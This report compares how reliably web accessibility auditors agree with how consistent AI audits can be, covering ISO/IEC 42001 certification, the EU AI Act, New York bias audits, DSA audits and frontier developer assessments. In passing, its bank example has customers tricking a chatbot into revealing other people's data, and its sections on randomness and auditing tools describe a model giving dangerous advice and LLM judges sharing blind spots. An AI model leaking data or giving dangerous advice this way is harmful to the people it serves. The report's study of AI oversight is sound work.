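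W3C plans to define a default set of browsers and assistive technologies for testing, though it has not yet chosen them. Anyone who claims conformance will have to state which set they used. This might also prevent some disagreements. In 2016, students disagreed about visible focus and text zooming partly because of differences between browsers.

The March 2026 draft of WCAG 3.0 had three conformance levels called Bronze, Silver and Gold (Nakamura, 2026, *WCAG 3.0の更新(2026年3月版)*). By September, W3C had replaced them with a single conformance level. W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* describes six reporting tiers. The first covers requirements whose violation could injure a disabled person or expose them to unreasonable financial, medical, legal, privacy or security risk. The second adds requirements whose violation can stop someone from proceeding, and the third, conformance, adds those whose violation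 only hinders them. Bronze, Silver and Gold are now the three tiers above conformance.

Tiers can preserve the difference between a nearly perfect site and an unusable one even when an auditor makes a mistake. For example, if an auditor wrongly fails a requirement of the "hinder" type, the site loses its conformance but stays in the second tier. But tiers also create more boundaries for auditors to disagree about. And because W3C assigns each requirement to a type by the worst harm its violation could cause, a trivial fault can push a site down as far as a severe one. W3C is also considering replacing the tiers below and above conformance with a score.

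To reach Bronze or higher, an organisation would need to make statements about its own practices, which W3C calls assertions. A company might assert, for example, that it tested its video transcripts with people who need them and fixed the problems they found. It would have to publish who made the statement, when they made it and when the testing took place. W3C only recommends that the company keep internal records of the number of participants and the details of the solutions. In its explainer, W3C acknowledges that independent testers cannot verify the work behind an assertion. They can check only that the statement is properly documented.

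Assertions could make audits look highly reliable without anyone checking what the company did, because two auditors would almost always agree on whether a statement has a date. But assertions do offer a way to recognise work that the testability rule excluded. The draft's examples include reviews for plain language, and the explainer mentions a guideline called Clear Language, more than 20 years after the working group removed its predecessor. W3C has not decided whether to require any assertions for conformance.

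### How the choices compare

Step-by-step instructions have the best evidence of improving agreement, because Bailey and Pearson measured the same students with and without them. The gain was about six points in one experiment with beginners, and the later trial suggests it may be smaller on some websites.

ACT rules rank next, but only for automated checkers. Published results show that many products now give the expected answers on the same examples, which is a reasonable first step towards agreement on real pages. For human auditors, the case for both ACT rules and the ICT Testing Baseline depends on the plausible idea that people who follow the same procedure will disagree less. WCAG 3 ranks lower still because auditors cannot use it yet. W3C expects to need several more years to finish it, which leaves time to test draft requirements on groups of auditors and rewrite the ones they disagree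 on.

Testable wording is the lowest priority. W3C required every criterion in WCAG 2.0 to be testable, but in Brajnik's direct comparison, auditors agreed slightly more when they used the older, vaguer checkpoints.

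## Training, examining, accrediting and pairing auditors

A certifier that has no say over the wording of the criteria can still choose who applies them. It can require experienced auditors, an exam or accredited firms, or it can send two auditors instead of one. Researchers have measured how experience and pairing affect audit results. The bodies that run exams and accreditation have described their requirements at length but have published almost nothing on whether their auditors agree.

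### What experience adds

Apart from the 2012 experiment, two studies compared experts with beginners. In the first, the 2011 study of barriers to particular groups of users, the 19 experts worked much faster than the 57 non-experts, and their results were more valid and more reliable. Finding all the problems took three experts or 14 non-experts.

It is surprising that it took as many as 14 non-experts. Brajnik and colleagues quote figures showing that one non-expert found 50% of the barriers on average, and two working separately found 71% between them. If each had found a random half, seven people would have found more than 99%. Most beginners therefore probably miss some of the same barriers, and a client cannot make up for inexperience by hiring one or two more beginners.

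In the 2014 experiment by Bailey and colleagues, six professionals and 28 students applied the same 15 step-by-step checks to the home page of the gym chain Fitness First, rating each check "met", "partly met" or "not met". Max-agreement was 76% among the professionals, who all had more than ten years' experience, and 62% among the students. Part of that gap is due to group size. By a rough calculation from the published results, six students picked at random would have reached 66–70%, which narrows the gap from 14 points to between six and ten. The professionals were also all recruited through one organisation, AbilityNet, so they may have shared some of its working habits.

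The students differed from the professionals more in their answers than in how often they agreed among themselves. Only 48% of the students' ratings matched the professionals' most common rating. On the check for link names, 57% of the students chose "met" and the rest "partly met", while four of the six professionals chose "not met" because they had noticed a few links with generic names.

Experience did not always increase agreement. The professionals split evenly on whether the page worked with a keyboard, while 75% of the students gave the same answer. The professionals may have disagreed more because they test more thoroughly and find more small faults, which they then have to weigh.

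### The Trusted Tester exam

US government agencies used to test websites against the same accessibility standard in different ways, and they got different results. According to *How to Test Websites for Accessibility*, a US government guide, the agencies could not share results, and vendors received mixed messages. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responded with the Trusted Tester programme, which combines a fixed test procedure with training and an exam.

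The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) Trusted Tester procedure incorporates the ICT Testing Baseline and covers only web content. For each test, DHS sets out what to examine, how to examine it with approved tools, and how to decide the result. Testers can do most of the tests in any order. First-time candidates need an estimated 40–80 hours of training, according to *DHS Trusted Tester Program Updates*. When DHS moved the programme to WCAG 2.0 in 2018, testers certified under version 3 had to retrain and recertify.

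In the practical exam for Trusted Tester certification, candidates evaluate several pages of web content and record their results. They must first pass a practice exam of the same kind. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Trusted Tester Program Frequently Asked Questions* gives a pass mark of 90 for both exams. DHS lowered it to 85% in April 2024 "to make the certification more attainable for learners", according to *Trusted Tester for Web Certification Courses Version 5.1.3 Now Available* (2024).

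Suppose the mark is the share of pass-or-fail questions that a candidate gets right. Two testers who each get 90% right, and whose errors are independent, give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). At 85%, they agree about 75% of the time. The lower pass mark could therefore reduce agreement between the weakest certified testers by about seven points. Most testers presumably score above the minimum, so they would agree more often than this. But agreement on real pages may be lower, because the exam, like the benchmarks for AI auditors, probably contains few of the borderline cases that divide auditors.

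Agencies that adopt the process accept results only from certified testers. According to *DHS Trusted Tester Process & Certification Program*, the process provides "repeatable and reliable conformance test results", but the page gives no figures. DHS does not appear to have published data on how well certified testers agree with each other. It could probably produce some with little extra work, because candidates who take the same version of the exam test the same pages independently. In a stronger test, several certified testers would audit a real federal website, and so would equally experienced auditors who do not follow the process.

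Some practitioners think the programme has the wrong priority. In a 2022 W3C mailing-list discussion that included Shikli, who runs a testing firm, one participant argued that the programme reduces testing to a checklist that "prioritises repeatability over accuracy". This participant thought complex modern code needs investigation, which the procedure doesn't allow for. Another participant, who had trained at Shikli's firm, thought the programme gave junior testers a good grounding but didn't produce a robust audit. Both may be right about its limits, but agencies that want to exchange results have good reason to value repeatability. If two certified testers consistently miss the same fault, agencies at least know which kind of fault to check for separately.

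The International Association of Accessibility Professionals uses multiple-choice exams for its certificates. A candidate can pass without auditing a page, so there is less reason to expect two certificate holders to rate a page the same way than if both held the Trusted Tester certificate.

### Europe's attempt at a common mark

In the early 2000s, several European countries had their own accessibility marks, all based on WCAG but run by different organisations. BrailleNet's *Supporting the creation of an eAccessibility Mark* (2006) describes a project, part-funded by the European Commission, to bring them together. Its participants found seven marks in operation and feared that each scheme would interpret the guidelines in its own way.

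The project led to CWA 15554, an agreement that the European standards body CEN published in 2006. It allowed three kinds of assurance: a declaration by the supplier, an inspection, or product certification. It also recommended a central European institute to harmonise interpretation of the guidelines, license a common mark, register the websites that held it and monitor the market.

The project also surveyed people interested in web accessibility. In the first survey, with 401 valid responses, nearly half were willing to pay for a third-party assessment. In the second, with 241, 86% considered third-party certification the most trusted method. These figures show demand for a mark, but not whether inspectors from two national schemes would agree about the same website. The project's proposal for aligning the marks covered contracts, general principles and auditors' qualifications, and left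 the detailed criteria and tests to a separate methodology.

Europe never adopted a common third-party mark for web accessibility. The Irish edition of the agreement, *Specifications for a Web Accessibility Conformity Assessment Scheme* (2006), was withdrawn in June 2016.

### Accredited inspectors in the Netherlands

*Van controle naar in control* (van Vlerken-Thonen, 2012) examined the Dutch Drempelvrij ("free of barriers") mark for the Dutch interior ministry. Inspection firms needed accreditation under ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for inspection bodies, and the accreditation council checked them every year. All firms had to follow the same document on sampling, permitted margins of error and rating. If they disagreed about what a requirement meant, a committee decided.

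Accreditation covered only the 16 most basic checkpoints, although a government website had to meet all 125 of the Dutch guidelines to get the full mark. By 2012 nobody could say for certain why accreditation excluded the rest. An employee of an inspection firm suggested that they were arbitrary. Another suggestion was that they were too hard to define precisely. If so, accreditation left out the requirements inspectors were most likely to disagree on.

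Website owners noticed that results could change from one annual inspection to the next. The government's own website about the guidelines, webrichtlijnen.nl, earned the mark in 2011 without much trouble. A year later, inspectors found far more problems, although the site had hardly changed. Van Vlerken-Thonen suggests that a different sample of pages and ordinary human variation could explain the difference. One website could also lose the mark for a fault while another with the same fault kept it.

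The foundation behind the mark rejected the complaint that its inspections were arbitrary, citing the common framework, the committee and the accreditation council's regular checks. None of these shows how often two inspectors agree. Van Vlerken-Thonen used the 2012 experiment by Brajnik and colleagues for a figure on agreement. This suggests that the scheme had no figure of its own.

Few government websites obtained the mark. Van Vlerken-Thonen gives totals of about 30 and 45, out of 2,000 to 3,000 that had to follow the guidelines. An inspection against the full set of guidelines cost €1,500–3,000 and had to be repeated every year. She mainly recommended that public bodies account openly for their progress, with an inspection as one piece of evidence. European law has since moved in that direction. Kollotzek, Zimmermann and colleagues explain in *Comparison of Manual Evaluation Methods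 for Assessing the Accessibility of Websites* that a 2016 directive requires public bodies to publish an accessibility statement for their websites.

In Spain, the certification body AENOR has issued certificates for meeting a national standard based on WCAG. As in the Netherlands, an accreditation council can confirm that a certifier follows its procedures without ever having two of the certifier's auditors assess the same website.

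### Two auditors who work separately

The simplest way to use a second auditor is to have both work alone and then merge their lists of violations. Brajnik and colleagues calculated in 2012 that two experienced evaluators working this way would find at most 76% of the true problems, with 24% false positives. No other combination of two independent audits did better overall.

Adding a second expert helps less than it would if experts missed violations independently. In the 2010 figures, a single expert found 68% of the violations, so two experts with independent misses would find 90% between them. The shortfall suggests that experts tend to miss the same violations, although the two papers may have calculated their figures differently.

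Novices found slightly more than experts when their results were merged, 78%, but 46% of the violations they reported were false. The main benefit of hiring two experts instead of two novices is therefore a shorter and more accurate list, which matters to an owner who has to pay a developer to repair every item.

### Two auditors who confer

Two auditors usually discuss their findings before they report. W3C has long recommended collaboration, but nobody had measured its effect on accessibility audits until a 2016 experiment by Brajnik and colleagues. The participants were 20 students from an undergraduate web development course that included about 14 hours of lectures on accessibility. Each student had ten days to rate one page on the 38 A and AA criteria. The researchers then randomly paired students who had rated the same page and gave each pair a week to agree on a joint set of ratings.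 They did not tell the pairs how to resolve disagreements.

Accuracy was nearly the same for single auditors (59%) and pairs (60%). Sensitivity rose from 57% to 65% with pairs, while correctness fell from 56% to 54%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Max-agreement rose from 79% to 89%, which Brajnik and colleagues count as a gain in reliability.

Much of that gain could come from having half as many pairs as students. On the page with the most raters, ten students became five pairs. That change alone would have raised max-agreement from about 49% to 56% if everyone had rated at random. Any-two agreement, which doesn't have this bias, rose only from 67% to 72%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

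The discussions changed few outcomes. In 87% of cases, a student's own rating and the pair's rating had the same outcome, such as a correctly reported violation or a false fail. Of the 79 that changed, 43 became right and 36 wrong. When only one member of a pair had reported a violation, the pair usually kept it in their joint report, whether it was real (17 of 24 kept) or false (29 of 47 kept).

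Pairs seldom corrected a mistake that both members had made. In 23 cases, both had reported the same false violation, and the pair dropped it in only one. In nine cases, both had missed a violation, and the pairs found three of these when they talked. Brajnik and colleagues recommend that auditors also discuss the ratings they agree on and look especially hard at violations that both have reported.

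### Whether to confer or merge

Brajnik and colleagues also found that pairs who conferred missed 35% of violations, while two novices whose lists the researchers merged in the 2012 experiment missed only 22%. They concluded that interaction reduces sensitivity by 13 percentage points, but the two figures come from different students, and the 2012 experiment used an additional page.

The published counts from 2016 allow a comparison within the same group of students. They cover 306 combinations of pair and criterion, 81 with a real violation and 225 without.

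| Way of reporting | Real violations missed | False fails where there was no violation |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 26% | 21% |
| Pair after conferring | 16% | 23% |
| Everything either student reported | 11% | 31% |
| Only what both students reported | 41% | 10% |

The table omits repeated ratings of the same criterion, but the published sensitivity figures include them, so the two are not directly comparable. In the table, auditors who conferred missed only five percentage points more of the violations than they would have by merging their two lists, and they recorded fewer false fails. The loss from conferring therefore looks much smaller than 13 points.

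No method in the table is best for every purpose. Owners who want to find barriers should merge the lists, because they can check each report and dismiss the false ones. For a certificate, the choice depends on whether wrongly failing a site or wrongly passing one does more harm. Suppose two auditors make independent errors, and each has a false-fail rate of 2% and a sensitivity of 55%. If one report is enough to fail a site, they pass a site that meets all 38 criteria 22% of the time, compared with 46% for a single auditor. If a failure counts only when both auditors report it, they pass that site 98% of the time, but they also pass a site with a single violation 69% of the time.

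The students had similar training, so they had little to teach each other. Brajnik and colleagues expect larger gains from mixed teams, such as an accessibility specialist and a usability expert, but they tested neither mixed teams nor pairs of experienced auditors.

### Germany's BITV-Test

Germany's BITV-Test, first published in 2004, uses two auditors. In the 2020 version, which Kollotzek and colleagues describe, the first evaluator selects the pages and a quality-assurance evaluator approves the selection. Two evaluators then test the same pages independently and meet to discuss their results. The quality-assurance evaluator reviews the results and can send them back for correction several times before the client gets the report.

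The test also uses a graded scale. *The case for a WCAG-based evaluation scheme with a graded rating scale* (Fischer and Wyatt, 2011) argues that pass-or-fail ratings make audits less reliable, because auditors have to set a cutoff for faults that vary in degree. If one minor image among many has a poor text alternative, an auditor must either fail the whole page or ignore the fault, and two auditors can easily choose differently.

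In the version that Fischer and Wyatt helped to develop, evaluators rated 50 checkpoints on five levels.

| Rating | Share of the checkpoint's points |
|---|---|
| Pass | 100% |
| Marginally acceptable | 75% |
| Partly acceptable | 50% |
| Marginally unacceptable | 25% |
| Fail | 0% |

Each checkpoint was worth one to three points, depending on how serious its barriers were, and the maximum total was 100. A site with at least 90 points counted as accessible. The poor text alternative would be "marginally acceptable", and the site would lose 0.75 of the three points for that checkpoint. It would lose all three for a crucial image button with no text alternative.

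With five options, two evaluators will choose the same one less often, but most of their disagreements should matter less. If one chooses 75% and the other 50% on a three-point checkpoint, their totals differ by 0.75 points, whereas a pass-or-fail disagreement would make them differ by three. The scale helps little with oversights, because an evaluator who misses the button may still give full marks. It also leaves a sharp threshold at 90 points, and a site could fail three of the most important checkpoints outright and still get 91.

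In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, professionals could rate a check "partly met", and they disagreed about the value of this intermediate rating. One found it useful to be able to grade problems. Another said it "felt more subjective" than a strict WCAG audit, and a third wanted to know whether one unmet point made a check "partly met" or "not met". The BITV-Test deals with this partly through arbitration, in which evaluators often look up how earlier tests rated similar faults.

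Fischer and Wyatt say that, in their experience, the five-point scale is "quite reliable", and they planned to publish statistics comparing each evaluator's ratings with the final ones. Five years later, Brajnik and colleagues noted that no published evidence supported the claim of better reliability, and no agreement figures appear to have come out since. The planned comparison would also be somewhat circular, because the evaluators negotiate the final ratings. In every test, both evaluators rate the same pages before they meet, so how often those first ratings match would be a better measure. Publishing it would give the largest body of evidence yet on professional auditors.

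In the arbitration Fischer and Wyatt describe, only the checkpoints that the two evaluators rated differently are reviewed, so it can catch one evaluator's oversight but not a mistake they share. A contest run by the US organisation Knowbility has a similar gap. Two evaluators score each website, and a more experienced judge steps in if their totals are more than 15 points apart. But two evaluators can report quite different faults and still reach similar totals, in which case the judge doesn't review the differences.

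### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors may also be too lenient because of who hires them. The least independent assessment is a vendor's declaration about its own product. *Assessing the accuracy of vendor-supplied accessibility documentation* (DeLancey, 2015) compared such declarations for library databases with tests of the products and found inaccuracies. Some differences between declarations and tests are to be expected, given how often trained auditors differ. But in the Netherlands, a government helpdesk began checking website owners' own claims of conformance in late 2008, and by 2012 it had not been able to verify any of them. According to van Vlerken-Thonen, this was because every claim lacked a sound inspection report. Some of those websites may still have conformed.

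Hiring an independent firm does not fully remove the problem, because the owner usually chooses and pays the firm. Some Dutch organisations that wanted the Drempelvrij mark asked around for the least strict inspection firm. Accreditation did not prevent this, although it required firms to be impartial and inspect in the same way. When owners can pick their inspector, even honest differences in strictness bias the results, because lenient firms attract more clients.

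The best evidence on changing this arrangement comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in which some industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors as usual. For the other plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had independent teams repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so they could not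 say how much each contributed. Random assignment would stop a website owner from shopping for a lenient inspector, and repeat audits of a sample of sites would provide the missing data on how often inspectors agree.

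## What AI auditors judge and how it differs from accessibility

Companies usually choose their AI auditors too. They also pay for most third-party audits of their algorithms, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). But nearly all accessibility auditors apply WCAG, whereas AI auditors vary in what they judge and which texts they judge it against. As of late 2026, there are five main kinds of AI audit.

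| Kind of audit | What the auditor judges | Against which text | Who audits | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | How an organisation manages its AI | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier the organisation hires | A national accreditation body |
| EU AI Act conformity assessment | A high-risk AI system | The Act and, once they exist, European standards | Often the maker itself, sometimes a designated outside body | National authorities |
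| New York City bias audit | Selection rates or scores from a hiring tool | Local Law 144 and the city's rules | An independent auditor | No accreditor |
| Digital Services Act audit | A large platform's compliance, including how it handles risks to society | The Act and codes of conduct | A firm the platform hires | No accreditor, but the European Commission gets the reports |
| Frontier developer assessment | Safety and security claims, models and company practices | Mostly the company's own policies and an agreed scope | Research organisations under contract | Apparently nobody yet |

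### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing the AI that an organisation builds, buys or uses. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk controls and continual improvement. An auditor who certifies a bank under this standard checks whether the bank has a working system for finding and fixing its chatbot's wrong answers, but does not test whether the chatbot answers correctly.

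A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set rules for the certifiers since July 2025. India's accreditation board, NABCB, reproduces many of them in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), together with the older rules for certifiers of any management system. An auditor needs at least four years' work experience in information technology or data protection, one year's work related to AI, and 24 hours of training. Auditors must also have some experience of auditing management systems, but it can be in quality or information security rather than AI. The selection criteria do not require candidates to audit a case with known faults, as the Trusted Tester exam does.

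The first audit has two stages. Auditors study the company's documents, then interview staff, observe work and read a sample of records to check whether the company follows its own policies. Someone who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit in each of the next two years and for a recertification audit in the third. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products or services, so a bank that holds one cannot advertise its chatbot as certified.

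National accreditation bodies check the certifiers, partly by watching them audit. In September 2025 UKAS, the British accreditation body, had seven certifiers close to finishing its first round and 12 more in a second. BSI was the first to be accredited, according to BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026). In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the documents for certifiers seeking accreditation.

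The standard's publishers expect these rules to make audits consistent. ISO (2025) says that ISO/IEC 42006 ensures certifiers work "consistently and credibly", and IEC (2025) says that the requirements support "competence, consistency and reliability". Neither gives a measurement of consistency. A certifier has to monitor its auditors through on-site evaluation, reviews of their reports and feedback from clients or the market. An observer at an audit can see whether the auditor asks sensible questions, but not whether another auditor would reach the same findings.

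### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems. Some of these systems are for sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometrics. Others are part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. The maker has to show that a system meets the requirements before selling it, but often does this without outside review.

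Among the sensitive uses, only biometric systems can require a notified body, an assessor designated by a national authority. The maker of a hiring tool does its own assessment. For AI in products, existing safety law largely determines who does the assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, clarifies that adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically bring in a notified body.

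The Omnibus also limits each notified body to the kinds of AI it has been designated to assess. A body designated for image-processing AI in medical devices needs a further designation to assess emotion recognition. For 18 months, however, bodies already designated under product law may assess the AI in those products under certain conditions.

Hardly anyone has had to carry out these assessments yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules were postponed partly because the European standards bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline for turning the Act's requirements into detailed specifications. According to the European Commission,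 a maker who follows these standards will be presumed to comply with the requirements. Without the standards, an assessor has to decide what the Act means by an "appropriate level of accuracy".

### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor must not have helped develop or use the tool and must have no financial interest in its maker or the employer, but needs no licence or accreditation.

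For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30, or 0.80. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the auditor reports the numbers without deciding whether the tool is fair.

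### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. These audits concern AI because algorithms choose much of what users see. The Omnibus also makes the Act's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing AI built into such platforms.

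Some obligations, such as publishing a contact address, are easy to check, but others need much more judgement. Platforms must assess risks to elections, public health and children, among other things, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The Act requires auditors to be independent and have proven expertise, but does not require accreditation. The European Commission, which supervises the platforms, can reach a different conclusion from the auditor's.

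### Outside assessment of frontier developers

The developers of the most capable AI models let some outside organisations examine non-public information. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed that such audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including AI systems it uses only internally, and compare its practices with regulations, its own policies and good industry practice.

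The proposal has four assurance levels. Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they would see more non-public information and take less on trust. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors would be able to rule out significant deception by the company.

Access has since improved at two developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently,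 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

### Whether AI auditors can be certified or accredited

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to raise the quality of AI auditing and similar services: certifying individual professionals, certifying the procedures that firms use, and accrediting the firms. The government decided that the market was not mature enough to benefit fully from the last two. It warned that certifying procedures could suggest a consensus that does not exist, because experts are still working out how best to assess AI.

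The government thought certifying individuals had the most near-term potential, but that it should not start immediately. Certificates already existed, but their quality was hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them. Firms mostly trained auditors themselves, which makes auditors from different firms more likely to apply different standards. The government therefore planned a code of ethics and a skills framework first, with auditing as a possible starting point for professional certification. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, now leads this part of the work.

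BSI's accreditation a few months later is consistent with these findings because it covers only one service, certifying management systems, which UKAS was already piloting when the government published its roadmap. A firm that tests models for bias or dangerous capabilities cannot rely on that accreditation to show that its tests are sound.

### One AI clause and one accessibility criterion

W3C's old definition of testable, a reliable algorithm or 80% agreement among knowledgeable evaluators, works for AI standards too.

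WCAG's success criterion 2.4.2 requires that "Web pages have titles that describe topic or purpose." Software can check that a title exists, and every auditor sees the same title, so auditors only have to judge whether it describes the page. All 20 students in Brajnik and colleagues' 2016 experiment gave this criterion the same rating, though auditors might disagree about a title such as "Page 2".

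ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certification audit to ensure that the client, based on its risk assessment, "has identified the necessary controls". Suppose a bank's risk assessment includes the risk that its chatbot will misstate fees, and the bank's control is to read 50 conversations a month. One auditor might accept this because the risk has a control. Another might want a stronger control because, if the chatbot misstates a fee in one conversation in 1,000, the bank's sample will contain no such error in 95% of months (0.999⁵⁰). A third might object that the risk assessment overlooks customers who trick the chatbot into revealing other people's data. The clause does not specify how much risk may remain, so all three could defend their answers.

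No algorithm can check this clause, and nobody appears to have tested whether 80% of auditors would agree on it. They might well agree if they all took it to mean that every listed risk needs some control. But the bank would then pass even with a control that rarely catches anything, just as a photograph of a ramp labeled "staircase" passes a check that only requires a text alternative to exist.

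Criterion 2.4.2 is one of the easiest in WCAG. Criterion 1.1.1 is harder because it requires a text alternative to serve an "equivalent purpose", which is about as vague as "necessary". But an accessibility auditor can still compare the text with the picture, while the bank's auditor has to imagine what could go wrong.

### Precision of the criteria

ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately vague because the same standard has to suit both a hospital and a software company. Sartoretto (2025), in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, calls it "intentionally general", a lesson from a pilot by Canada's accreditation body. For higher-risk uses, the pilot's organisers recommend adding sector-specific testable criteria and sampling rules to reduce "interpretive drift". That is sensible, but more testable wording did not improve agreement in Brajnik's comparison of WCAG 1.0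 and 2.0, so certifiers should measure whether these additions help.

New York's audits are far more precise, because two auditors who apply the same formula to the same data get identical ratios. Accessibility auditors can't expect that level of agreement when they judge text alternatives. New York's auditors still have some choices to make, such as whether to leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

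| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio without group C | Impact ratio with group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 200 | 48 | 24% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 50% | – | 1.00 |

In this example, group B's ratio is either 0.80 or 0.48, depending on whether six people are included. A clearer rule could remove this difference entirely, which is rarely possible with a judgement about a picture. But a repeatable number may still measure the wrong thing. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

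Frontier assessments have the least fixed criteria. Brundage and colleagues want a standardised process but also want auditors to be free to choose methods and define their own metrics. That freedom makes it harder for a company to prepare for the test, but it also means that two auditors may test different things. Their reports would be more like usability experts' open lists of problems, which overlapped very little, than like completed WCAG checklists.

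### What the auditor can see

An AI auditor usually has to negotiate for access, whereas anyone can open a public web page and read its code. The UK government found that AI auditors often struggle to get what they need. Companies worry about trade secrets, and some have not kept the relevant records.

Under ISO/IEC 42006, the client tells the certifier in advance which information it cannot show, such as source code or raw data. The certifier then decides whether a proper audit is possible without it. Two certifiers could decide differently, and a client turned away by one could try the other. OpenAI's four assessors may also reach different conclusions because their agreements cover different matters.

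AI auditors may not agree on what to audit. In accessibility audits, W3C defines the unit of conformance as a full web page. For the bank's chatbot, one auditor might test only the language model, while another includes the customer database and the staff who handle complaints. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that consider how the parts of an AI system work together. About two-thirds proposed or discussed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and the proposals included more than 28 different approaches. Davis and colleagues also found that access to information strongly influenced how people designed audits. Their search ended in 2024, so practice may have become more uniform since.

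Limited access can also make auditors agree more. If a company gives two auditors the same selection of records, both will miss whatever it left out. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the evidence usually consists of logs and reports from the audited system itself, which the system or its provider could have altered. Even an unaltered record may be incomplete. They describe a company that checked 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of the content.

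### Change and randomness

A developer can keep a fixed version of a model for a second auditor to test, just as researchers can store a copy of a web page. It is harder to preserve everything around the model, such as filters, connected software and the way people use it. Company policies change more slowly, so audits of management systems should be easier to repeat after a few months than tests of a model.

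Someone also has to decide when a change to a system is large enough to require a new assessment. Under the EU AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. Assessors might disagree about whether an update that improves a hiring tool's rankings is a significant change.

AI systems also behave randomly, unlike a stored web page. A language model can answer the same question safely nine times and dangerously the tenth. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2% of attempts, and two auditors each make 50 attempts. Each has a 36% chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.98⁵⁰), so there is a 46% chance that only one reports the problem. If each makes 300 attempts, both will almost certainly see it.

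Randomness is therefore easier to deal with than differences in judgement, because auditors can run more tests. But it remains a problem for systems close to a limit. If a standard allowed dangerous answers in at most 2% of attempts, about half of all auditors would fail this model, however many attempts they made.

### Whether there is a correct answer

Researchers can measure how often accessibility auditors are wrong by planting faults in a page or asking experts for the right ratings. An impact ratio also has a correct value once the auditor has settled on the data and the groups. The bank's "necessary controls" have no such reference answer. A leak of account data by the chatbot suggests that a control was missing, but a year without a leak does not prove that the controls were adequate. When two auditors disagree about the controls, it may be impossible to say which one is wrong.

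Researchers could get around this by writing the records of a fictional company, planting gaps in them and asking several certifiers to audit it. This would work best for obvious gaps, such as a listed risk with no control, but it could not determine how much risk a bank should accept.

AI auditing tools add a difficulty of their own, because they may share the blind spots of the system they audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how many independent opinions a group of n auditors provides when their errors have a correlation of ρ:

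Independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In one study, nine language models from seven model families, acting as judges, provided only about two independent votes. By the standard formula for effective sample size, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between judges, and even an unlimited number of such judges would provide less information than three independent ones. Automated audits may therefore make the same errors very consistently.

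### Objections to the comparison

Most accessibility experiments tested people working alone, many of them students. AI certifiers use qualified auditors, often in teams, and follow set rules for how long an audit should take. This should help, since auditors with enough time are less likely to overlook something. But experienced accessibility auditors also disagreed often, and conferring in pairs raised students' any-two agreement only slightly. An AI audit team may gain even less, because its leader assigns each member particular processes or areas to audit, so much of the evidence is seen by only one person. A single auditor can also do the whole audit.

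A more serious objection is that companies can fix the problems an auditor finds before the certifier decides. If one auditor reports six problems and another reports nine, the company can fix them and get its certificate in either case. On this view, auditors' rates of disagreement about single criteria are weak evidence of whether two certifiers would reach the same decision.

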